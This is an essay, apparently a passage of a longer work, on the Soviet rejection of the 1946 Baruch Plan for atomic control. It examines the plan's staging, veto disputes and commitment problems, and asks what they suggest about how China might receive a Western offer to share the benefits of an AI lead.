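# The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan and how China might read Western AI offers

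## The American atomic offer of 1946 and the question it raises about AI

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal for the international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served American presidents since the First World War, presented it to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would take charge of the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, and the United States would eventually give up its weapons. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal five days later, never accepted the American plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

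People who think about AI have taken a new interest in the episode. Some Americans propose that the United States, alone or with allies, secure a lead in advanced AI and then share the benefits with countries that accept limits. China is the most obvious recipient of such an offer, and anyone who expects Beijing to turn it down can point to the Soviet reply of 1946 as an obvious precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on what Washington offered and why Moscow declined.

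### The atomic monopoly

In 1946 the United States had two ways of making the explosive for a bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, a rare form of the metal, from ordinary uranium. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, counted these sites as only part of the monopoly, along with the bombs in stock, supplies of ore, theoretical knowledge, and a large group of people with skills that came only from practice. Britain and Canada shared some of the ore and the theory, but the plants and weapons were American. The United States still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe,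 2021).

The scientists who advised the government expected other countries to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, estimated in September 1944 that this could happen within four years. Barnard and colleagues wrote more cautiously of profound change within "five to twenty years". Competent physicists around the world already knew the main findings. Bomb-making required the same industry that every country wanted for its living standards, and the weapon's power gave other states an overwhelming reason to try. But some Americans argued that no other country had the experience or the factories to repeat the work.

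The expectation that the atomic monopoly would end anyway explains why a country would offer to give up such an advantage. Washington could trade the monopoly for something while it lasted. The consultants conceded that international control would probably hasten its loss, perhaps by a year or so, but would not cause it.

### The UN Atomic Energy Commission

The American, British and Canadian leaders agreed in November 1945 to seek control of atomic energy through the United Nations, and in December the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took the idea to Moscow. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Byrnes was surprised at how readily the Soviet side agreed. Moscow had put atomic energy last on a long agenda and asked only that the new commission answer to the UN Security Council in matters affecting security. This was a large change because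 the General Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members then stood closer to the United States, while any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could block a decision alone with a veto.

The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission* (1946), the resolution that set up the commission, followed the Soviet wish. The Assembly adopted it on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none. It gave seats to the eleven states then on the Security Council and to Canada. The Commission could only recommend. It was to make proposals for exchanging basic scientific information, keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and setting up safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", against cheating. The work was to go by stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. But the resolution did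 not settle whether the weapons had to be eliminated before or after the safeguards were in place, and much of the later quarrel was about that.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The US government still needed a proposal. Byrnes assigned it to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and the committee turned to five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power and development agency), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and three company executives. The consultants worked for a little over seven weeks and largely followed Oppenheimer's lead.

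The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered the usual proposal, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and rejected it. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb share many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator meant to do with the product. A single plant of one type used to separate uranium 235 would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. A government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

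Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run every plant that could produce bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Uranium was the natural point of control because it is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield explosive material, but only with uranium to start the process. With the Authority as the sole lawful operator, a uranium mine in national hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to guess at motives. Its discovery would give other countries an early warning.

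Governments and companies could keep the rest of the field: radioactive materials for medicine and research, small research reactors, and power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. The plan's division between safe and dangerous work therefore depended partly on denaturing, which experts then believed was possible. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible.

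The consultants also considered what would happen if the arrangement broke down. With a token guard at most, the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, so the consultants wanted its plants and stockpiles spread among countries in a "strategic balance". A government that seized those on its own soil would gain little, because its rivals could seize the ones on theirs. The consultants openly acknowledged that this was needed because Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and other nations could rely only on American good intentions or secret programmes of their own.

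That protection, however, would come only once the scheme was complete. Building it would take years, and the existing American plants would stay where they were in the meantime. Barnard and colleagues assured their readers that if the effort collapsed along the way, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". The order in which it would hand things over would be negotiated, and Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset. Washington published the report, so Soviet officials could read both its fair account of why other countries might fear the American monopoly and its promise to Americans that they would keep their advantage through the transition.

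### From Baruch's speech to the Soviet bomb

President Truman chose Baruch as the American delegate in March 1946. Baruch kept most of the report but added, among other things, punishments that no country could veto, and presented the result on 14 June. On 19 June the Soviet delegate replied with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed banning atomic weapons outright.

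Six months of debate and committee work followed. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report that kept to Baruch's principles and sent it to the Security Council. Ten states voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune* article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, listed the ten as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Nationalist government, which lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949, cast China's vote, so the vote does not indicate Beijing's views.

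Accounts of this vote disagree. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy dates it to 31 December. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home on the evening of 30 December confirms that the Commission had voted that day. The venue matters because a Soviet vote against the plan could have blocked it in the Council, while the Soviet abstention in the Commission let the report go forward with the objections to it unresolved.

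The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows the Council still discussing the report on 14 February. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March. The Commission produced a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, which recorded a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners, though it came four years after Hiroshima, about as long as Bush and Conant had expected.

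### What a lead-then-share proposal is

In a lead-then-share proposal, one state or coalition first secures an AI lead and then offers others its benefits in return for restraint. The state in front is the leader, and the rival trying to catch up is the follower. These plans are awkward because the follower has to decide when the leader is already ahead, and must judge whether a state in that position will keep its word.

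The 1946 offer fits this description only loosely. The United States already had its lead and did not need to win one. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also described a future in which the United States would have lost nearly all of its advantage in atomic energy. Under a lead-then-share proposal, the leader can instead keep the technology and share only its benefits, such as medicines or economic growth.

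The comparison is nonetheless common. In an interview for Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asked, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" The narrower question is whether the Soviet refusal helps predict how Chinese leaders would receive a lead-then-share proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early atomic years for lessons about technologies such as AI, warn that the period is to some extent a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. They advise readers to put less weight on the outcome than on how the people involved formed their beliefs and chose their strategies. Moscow's refusal alone is thus weak evidence about how Beijing would respond. The Soviet reasons for refusing might be better evidence, if China has similar ones.

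### Distrust and refusal

Whether a follower will distrust the offer is a separate question from whether it will refuse it. The follower might distrust the offer because it suspects the leader of using the terms to stay ahead, or because it expects the leader to go back on them later. But governments do sign agreements with states they distrust if the terms protect them against cheating, and the strategic balance of plants was an attempt to write such terms for countries that feared one another. A government can also refuse an offer it fully believes because it prefers to have the weapon.

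The Soviet case shows how hard it is to separate distrust of an offer from a desire for independence. In October 1946 Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, reported a private talk with the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev, which the Department of Energy describes as one of the few exchanges of its kind on record. Sobolev said that the Soviet Union had no interest in the Baruch proposals and wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control. On its face, better American promises would not have removed this objection. Sobolev had spoken of independence, but Lindsay concluded that the two systems of government could reach no general understanding based on mutual trust. The evidence is also a single remark, recorded in an American's account.

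Soviet documents point to a similar mixture. Stalin and the foreign minister, Molotov, paid careful attention to the talks but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Distrust of the Americans could explain their doubt that an agreement was possible, but their doubt that it was desirable might have remained whatever guarantees were offered. The Soviet Union was also already working on a bomb, with the help of information its spies had taken from Los Alamos, as Summerscales notes. This gave it an alternative to the American offer that a country without a programme would not have had.

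A Chinese official who calls an American AI plan a scheme for holding other countries down is expressing distrust, which is easy to do and is not enough to predict that China would refuse the plan. Such a prediction also requires some idea of what Beijing believes it could achieve on its own, how soon, and what terms it would be offered. A suspicious government might still accept a deal if it expects to fall further behind, but it has less reason to accept even an honest one if it expects to catch up within a few years.

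## How the Baruch Plan's stages favoured the United States

Baruch told the Commission that control would have to come in successive stages, and that the treaty should either fix those stages or set out a way of moving from one to the next. His speech gave no timetable, but his proposals for information, ore, factories and bombs imply a rough order. The order mattered because a scheme that took years to build could easily fail halfway, and the order determined what each country would have if it did.

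### From the treaty to the last bomb

The first American concession was information. Baruch offered the Commission enough to understand the proposals and made anything further depend on ratification of the treaty. Acheson's committee had already outlined how this might work in its letter introducing the report by Barnard and colleagues. The United States would disclose some theory during the talks and most of the remaining science when governments set up the authority. It would share industrial know-how when the authority was ready to run plants, and keep the construction of the bomb secret until the authority took up research on explosives. This part of the sequence, at least, slightly favoured the Soviet Union, which would give up nothing physical while the talks lasted. If they collapsed, it would have learned a little more physics, and the United States would still have its bombs and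 plants.

After ratification, the Soviet government would have had to let the authority's staff move freely in and out of the country. One of the staff's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch argued that nobody could plan fairly for mining and distribution until everyone knew where the ore was. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the United States would not have reciprocated at this point. This is slightly too strong, because the survey would have covered every country, and under the Acheson–Lilienthal Report all members would have had to tell the authority everything they knew about raw materials.

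The burden was unequal all the same. The United States already had bombs, so the size of its ore reserves was no longer among its most important secrets. American officials knew little about Soviet ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it was low-grade and that Soviet engineers could not exploit it quickly. A survey would have shown whether he was right and where the mines were. If the process had stopped there, Washington would have kept its bombs, plants and freedom to make more, and would have had a much better idea of how soon the Soviets could build a bomb. Moscow would have kept its mines and laboratories and gained some science through the authority, but lost much of the secrecy that protected its programme.

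The authority would then bring the ore under its "dominion" and take over the management of every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material. The Soviet Union would have to give up any national bomb programme. The United States would hand over its industrial know-how and the running of Oak Ridge and Hanford. This was a real concession, but the plants would still stand on American soil, and that advantage would shrink only as the authority built others abroad.

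Baruch warned that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consequences of a breakdown would depend heavily on when it happened. If it came before the authority had built anything in the Soviet Union, the Soviets would have to restart their programme from whatever remained, while the United States could take back its own plants. If it came some years later, both countries might be within a year of making bombs, though the United States would probably still have some in stock.

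The United States would give up its bombs last. Once an adequate system of control was working, with punishments in place, it would stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones as the treaty required, and make sure the authority knew how to make them. Baruch named no date, and he made the whole American contribution subject to the country's constitutional processes, which meant that Congress would have a say. *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the American bomb programme, describes a stockpile that would have shrunk as each stage of control took effect. Baruch promised less in his speech. He said that the United States would yield control of its atomic *activities* by stages, but would dispose of its bombs only after the system was in operation. Until then, the United States would have bombs and the Soviet Union would not. Once the process was complete, neither could lawfully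 own one, and both would have the protection of the strategic balance of plants.

### The hidden veto

Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could abandon the process partway through and keep what it had learned, without needing a special clause in the treaty. The Soviet Union could also have walked out, but by then it would have revealed what it had and would still have had no bomb.

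Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946 by comparing the negotiation to a card game. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its ore. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. He said the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards at once, and would then decide whether to go on playing.

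Baruch inherited this advantage from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which had already made control of raw materials the authority's first job. An agency that did not know where the uranium was could hardly tell whether anyone was mining it illegally. But the report also distinguished between steps that had to come in a certain order for the scheme to work and steps whose order governments could negotiate. It put the surrender of the American bombs and plants in the negotiable group, on the grounds that the sequence might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it could work. Washington could therefore have offered to stop making bombs earlier without wrecking the system of control.

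The consultants had not wanted to write about stages. As Wu recounts, Acheson's committee insisted, and Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants agreed that the change to international control had to be orderly, but they feared the new section would write distrust of other countries into the plan and make it look like an American product. They gave in because somebody else would have written the section if they had refused.

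It was also unclear who would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The Commission's December 1946 report gave this decision to the Commission itself. In principle, this limited the hidden veto, because a majority could rule that it was time for the United States to disarm. But ten of the twelve members had just voted for the American plan, and no one could have forced the only atomic power to comply.

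### Punishment without a veto

Baruch's most important addition to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was punishment for violations. The offences he listed in his speech were possessing a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto for these offences and keep it for everything else.

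The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement. They saw their scheme as a warning system that would give other countries about a year to respond, and they expected that a serious violation would probably end in war. According to Wu, when they and Acheson's committee met Baruch's group, they unanimously opposed his penalties as unworkable. President Truman approved the penalties anyway. When a reporter asked him about the veto at a press conference on 20 June, he endorsed all the plan's provisions (Truman Library, 1946).

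Baruch also reduced the authority's control over mining. He said that the form of control would depend on geology and economics, dropping the requirement that the authority own or lease the deposits, and asked for as little interference as possible with private business. Zaidi and Dafoe describe his version as more hawkish and more friendly to industry. They suggest several motives, including a wish to limit American losses if the plan failed and his refusal to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work.

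Baruch defended the veto change by arguing that a country that breaks an agreement should not be able to block its own punishment, a point that was hard to answer on its own. There would also be no time for a long debate if a government could turn a seized plant into a bomb within a year. The American delegation added that countries would accept the exception freely by signing the treaty, and that it applied only to atomic energy. *Russia Rejects Plan*, a report in the *Otago Daily Times* of 26 July 1946, quotes an American memorandum arguing that controls would be "wholly ineffective" if a state that had signed the treaty could veto their enforcement.

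But majority voting was likely to favour the United States. Wu suggests that the Commission may have accepted the American plan almost unchanged because of American influence in the United Nations, and notes that Moscow knew it could count on few votes. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the ten-to-nothing result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. A Soviet diplomat could have seen it as a preview of any future vote on whether the Soviet Union had cheated. The United States would also have lost its veto over punishment, but with that majority it was unlikely to need one. It had insisted on a general veto when governments negotiated the Charter, because the administration would not let other countries order American forces into action without its consent.

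Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief military adviser, urged Baruch to seek a rule allowing a majority of the Security Council to authorise atomic attacks in retaliation for the unlawful use of atomic bombs. Leahy thought fear of certain punishment was the only promising way to make countries obey. But as long as the United States alone had atomic bombs, such a vote could only have authorised an American attack.

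Several Americans, including Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the dispute over the veto was pointless. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond as they chose, including by going to war, and a veto in the Security Council would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and suggest that Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he could no longer compromise. The same reasoning implies that Moscow had little to lose by giving up its veto, though it would have lost some legal protection, because a hostile majority could then lawfully declare it a violator. Gromyko rejected the change outright in July.

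In 1947 the Soviet side proposed that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu considers this a missed opportunity to move the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of the inspectors' powers. She blames Baruch's rigidity, but he had left his post on 4 January, so his successors must share the responsibility.

### The American case for disarming last

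The United States had sent most of its wartime soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the American atomic monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of other countries' good faith. If they behaved badly, the process would go no further. He also thought that an unrelated crisis could wreck the scheme before it was complete. In a July letter to Baruch, quoted by Wu, Truman wrote that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

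The American delegation also argued on technical grounds that destroying weapons would achieve little unless the authority controlled the material inside them, because the uranium or plutonium from a dismantled bomb can be used in another. Baruch pointed out in his speech that governments' simple promises to renounce weapons had failed before.

Leahy wanted to wait even longer. He advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspectors had shown that their methods worked. The treaties had nothing to do with atomic inspection, but Leahy thought that having the bomb would help in negotiating them, so his advice was partly about keeping a diplomatic advantage. Time magazine reported in May 1946 that American officials regarded the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power politics. Soviet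 officials would have had some grounds to suspect that Washington enjoyed its monopoly and was in no hurry to end it.

The military arguments were reasonable, but they applied to both sides. The Americans could not be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret factory, or the Soviets that the United States would disarm after several years of inspections. The plan dealt with the American worry first. The United States might have helped by pausing bomb production while the authority surveyed the ore, since it would still have had its existing bombs, plants and skilled workers. Acheson's committee had left open the option of such a pause.

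The United States had only about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, although one of its war plans that month assumed that the air force had 196, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Secrecy kept even senior officials from knowing how small the stockpile was, and Truman was visibly shocked when he found out in 1947. The factories mattered more than the bombs, which strengthens the case that Washington could have offered something earlier.

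### American conduct during the talks

In July 1946 the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on a fleet of old warships. The second explosion came within a day of Gromyko's rejection of the American proposals in New York. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the tests as an example of rivalry between the American armed services, which were competing for influence over atomic weapons, though the timing made the tests easy to see as a threat.

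The United States also kept producing bombs, and its stockpile passed 100 in 1949. It broke no promise by doing so, since Baruch had offered to stop only when the control system was working. The Soviet Union did not pause its own programme either. But each new bomb strengthened the position the United States could fall back on if it abandoned the talks, and made the hidden veto slightly more valuable.

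Congress meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman (1946) signed on 1 August. The Act transferred the American programme from the army to a civilian agency, also called the Atomic Energy Commission, and prohibited the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act left room for an agreement, because a later treaty would override any conflicting part of the law, and Truman had asked in February for an agency that could carry out international agreements at once. But the Act's immediate effect was more secrecy. In its first report to Congress, the new Atomic Energy Commission (1947) listed the protection of secret information among its most important policy questions. Foreign governments could also see from the Act that Baruch and Truman could not carry out the American side of the bargain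 without Congress.

The United States was also securing uranium. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo produced the world's richest ore, and Summerscales notes that the United States kept control of it after the war partly to deny it to the Soviet Union. The Department of State's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists British and American papers on allocation from the spring of 1946, alongside telegrams to and from the American ambassador in Belgium. While Baruch proposed putting the world's uranium under an international authority, his government was buying up the best of it, much as the United States now restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. The purchases were a sensible precaution in case the talks failed, but they also gave Soviet leaders a reason to think the United States expected failure.

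### The commitment problem

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that states may fight even when both would be better off with a settlement, because they may be unable to trust each other to keep to it. Trust is especially difficult when a concession by one side strengthens the other in the next negotiation. Fearon's example was Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. In 1946 the Soviet Union faced a similar request, to allow a survey of its ore. This might have been even harder to concede than an island, because no one can give information back.

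Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large and rapid shifts in power lie behind many such failures. A weak state may promise to be moderate, but it cannot easily bind itself to that promise once it is strong. The United States similarly feared that if it disarmed early and the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret, no earlier promise would protect it. Both authors were writing about war, but their reasoning also applies to an arms race that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

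A small calculation shows how the order of the stages affects the decision. Suppose that a follower values a completed deal at S. If it carries out the early stages and the leader then stops, it is left with F. If it refuses and continues its own programme, it gets O. Let p be the chance that the leader delivers. Accepting is then worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the follower should accept only if

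p > (O − F) / (S − F).

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not an estimate of what anyone believed in 1946.

| Situation | S | F | O | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The early stages cost the follower a lot | 80 | 10 | 60 | 0.71 |
| The early stages cost it less | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0.50 |
| They cost it a lot, and it has nearly caught up | 80 | 10 | 70 | 0.86 |

In all three cases the follower prefers the completed deal to its own programme. It might still refuse, and a leader could mistake a refusal for a lack of interest in any agreement. If the completed deal stays the same, making the early stages less burdensome for the follower reduces the confidence it needs from 71% to 50%. Delay works against the leader, because O rises as the follower's own programme advances. A military study in the State Department's published papers urged action before other countries had the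 bomb.

Baruch's sequence would have left the Soviet Union badly off if the deal failed partway, since it would have revealed its ore and opened its territory long before the Americans disarmed. The hidden veto and the need for approval by Congress also gave Moscow reasons to think the deal was unlikely to be completed. Meanwhile, Soviet spies and scientists were making the alternative to a deal more attractive. But if Stalin preferred having a bomb even to a completed deal, no assurance that the deal would be completed could have made it attractive.

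The United States faced the same calculation. If it gave up its bombs first, its own F would be very low, because it might face the Soviet army and a secret Soviet bomb. Earlier American disarmament would have made the plan safer for Moscow but more dangerous for Washington. The usual remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side gains much by stopping after any one of them. Bombs and factories can be handed over a few at a time. A survey is harder to divide, although the authority could have surveyed a few regions, then waited for an American step, such as a halt in production, before surveying more.

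## The Soviet counterproposal and the reasons for refusal

Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its bombs. Andrei Gromyko's counterproposal of 19 June 1946 reversed that order, with the bombs eliminated first and control discussed afterwards. Gromyko was still defending this sequence in the Security Council two years later.

### The draft convention

Under Gromyko's draft, the signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. They would destroy all existing weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and would have six months to pass laws to punish violators. Gromyko recalled at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that the draft also classed any breach as a most serious crime against humanity. In practice, the three-month deadline applied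 only to the United States, because no other country had atomic weapons.

On the same day, Gromyko submitted a second paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he wanted to place two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and the other to ensure that countries kept to the agreement. The permanent members would keep their veto. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, so Soviet courts would be responsible for acting on any violation by the Soviet state.

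According to the Department of Energy, Gromyko said that governments should consider ways of ensuring compliance only after the convention was in effect. The United States could therefore have destroyed its last bomb before anyone had agreed to inspections in the Soviet Union, let alone begun them. If the talks on control then failed, the Soviet Union would not have given up or revealed anything. The Soviet plan would thus have given Moscow the same advantage that the American plan gave Washington, which was the ability to withdraw after the early stages with little loss.

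The draft did not protect the Soviet Union very well either. Its main obligations covered weapons, but not the plants or the uranium and plutonium taken out of dismantled bombs. Oak Ridge and Hanford could have kept running if the United States promised to make no more weapons. Moscow would have had to trust that the United States had declared every bomb and was not secretly building others. This was a strange proposal from such a suspicious government, which is one reason to doubt that Soviet leaders expected anyone to accept the draft.

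Gromyko argued that the ban had to come before controls. "Before you control anything you must decide for what purpose", he said in the Security Council in 1948, and the only purpose he could see was to enforce a ban. Inspection of atomic plants would supplement it. He answered the objection that a country might cheat by saying that this was true of every treaty, and that governments signed treaties anyway.

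The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had already answered this in July 1946. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper account of the debate, describes him listing earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles. The Soviet side preferred the example of poison gas, which governments had agreed to ban after the First World War. Gas was a better precedent, since the main armies in Europe had not used it against each other in the Second World War. But those armies had kept stocks of gas, and fear of retaliation may have restrained them more than the treaty did. Under Gromyko's draft, no country could lawfully have kept an atomic bomb to retaliate against one that cheated.

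### How each side read the other's offer

Within a week, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, called the Soviet draft "thoroughly disingenuous" (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). He thought it was meant to win Moscow the moral leadership on atomic weapons and to hide the basic issue, which was inspection.

Smith doubted that a logical refutation would be enough. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss the control of *all* weapons, provided that the talks led to unhampered international inspection of military sites and factories. He thought that Soviet acceptance would bring an age of universal peace, while refusal would show everyone how little the Soviet proposals were worth. He wanted Washington to make the offer only if it could do so sincerely, but he was still recommending a manoeuvre to counter what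 he took to be a Soviet one.

Officials in Washington were not convinced. Llewellyn Thompson, who ran the State Department's work on Eastern Europe, agreed that inspection was the basic issue but feared that Smith's idea might obscure it. *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (Doyle, 1946) passed on a blunter response from another part of the department, which suggested that the United States itself might not want "unhampered inspection of military establishments and means of production". That was a fair point against the American position as a whole. Baruch's plan would have opened American atomic plants to an international authority, but Smith was proposing to demand much more of both countries.

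Soviet readers had little chance to compare the two plans. In an earlier telegram, Smith reported that Soviet newspapers of 21 June quoted most of Gromyko's speech and mentioned that six governments had approved Baruch's proposals, but that the newspapers had not yet described the proposals.

Historians see propaganda motives on both sides. Zaidi and Dafoe, relying on the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, write that Moscow did not expect the Gromyko proposal to succeed and made it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. They also judge that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They cite another historian, Shane Maddock, for the more extreme view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy from the start. Still, each government could have wanted to embarrass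 the other and also believed its own objections.

### The rejection in July

Gromyko explicitly rejected the American plan on 24 July, and his objections went beyond the veto. According to the report on Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he also rejected the international authority itself. He argued that an independent agency was incompatible with the United Nations Charter and would damage the sovereignty on which the organisation rested, and that the Security Council already had all the powers it needed.

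A week later other delegates asked Gromyko to explain how the Soviet plan would work. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) quotes him as denying that punishment would be a purely national matter, since the Security Council could impose sanctions. But with the veto in place, the Council could not have imposed them on the Soviet Union or the United States, the two countries that mattered most. Gromyko added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. But when the French delegate, Alexandre Parodi, proposed at the same meeting that they ask the scientists whether effective control was possible, Gromyko said that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control.

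### Skobeltsyn's letter and Molotov's speech

Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote on 12 October to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He said the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. The historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Skobeltsyn complained of a "passive defense" and urged a more active stance.

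On 28 October 1946 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov gave that year's fullest Soviet attack on the Baruch Plan in a speech to the General Assembly, recorded in *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946). Holloway thinks the timing was probably no coincidence. Molotov said that the plan suffered from "a certain amount of egoism" and that, although it looked international, its real purpose was to protect the American monopoly. He also argued that it would violate the Charter by abandoning the unanimity of the great powers.

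Molotov then told the Americans that their monopoly would not last, because nobody could keep science and scientists under lock and key. If one side used atomic bombs, it might meet "atomic bombs and something else from the other side". The Soviet Union was almost three years from its first test, so he was presenting a forecast as a threat. He also quoted Stalin, who had said that there were at least two remedies for the danger of the American monopoly: it could not last long, and the world would prohibit the use of the bomb.

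Like Gromyko, Molotov put the ban before control. He wanted the ban immediately and said that it would create the right conditions for discussing control. He also tried to turn the argument about openness against the Americans, though the Soviet and American governments each tended to favour disclosure where the other had more to disclose. Two months earlier, the Soviet Union had asked all members of the United Nations to report where they kept troops and bases abroad, and Britain and the United States had opposed the request. The Soviet version left out former enemy territory, so Moscow would not have had to report its forces in Germany, Hungary and Romania.

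### The fifth point

Molotov's speech included a four-point disarmament proposal that did not mention inspection. American officials attacked the omission, and on 7 November Molotov (1946) told Stalin in *Cable No. 198* that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan over it. He therefore asked Stalin to approve a fifth point, which called for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies to check both the reduction of armaments and the ban on atomic weapons.

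Stalin replied two days later from Sochi, signing as "Druzhkov". In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (Stalin, 1946), he agreed but wanted to separate the two kinds of inspection. He wrote that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that inspection of ordinary armaments should stop once the reductions were over, because after that it was "not to our advantage". In Holloway's account this was Stalin's only comment, but Stalin also suggested in the cable that, instead of introducing a separate Soviet text on inspection, Molotov might add the Americans' own proposal to the Soviet one and call the result Russian-American. He did not specify which American proposal, but he is unlikely to have meant the whole Baruch Plan.

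Molotov redrafted the point with two commissions, a temporary one for armaments and a permanent one for the atomic ban. But on 25 November, in *Cable Nos. 423-424*, Molotov (1946) proposed leaving out the words showing that the first commission would be temporary, since they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. He said the delegation could raise the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin (1946) agreed on 27 November in *Incoming Cable No. 2151*.

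These exchanges mostly concern presentation. Molotov wanted inspection in the text because its absence was embarrassing, and he was willing to hide how long some of it would last. But Stalin was writing secretly to Molotov, his foreign minister, with no foreign audience to impress, and he still said that control of an atomic ban should be permanent. This is some evidence that he could have tolerated a form of inspection. It would have been mild, because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council, where he had a veto, and would have had nothing to check until the United States had agreed to give up its bombs.

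On 20 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Dekanozov (1946) also told Stalin that Ambassador Smith had spoken of President Truman's interest in atomic control and had asked for a meeting. Stalin and Truman could thus have discussed the matter away from the speeches in New York.

The two governments agreed on general principles. Stalin and Molotov accepted an American draft on the reduction of armaments as a basis and pressed for changes. On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously approved a resolution that, according to the Wilson Center, used most of Molotov's wording. It called for the prohibition of atomic weapons and for international control, but did not settle which should come first.

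### From the vote to the quota directive

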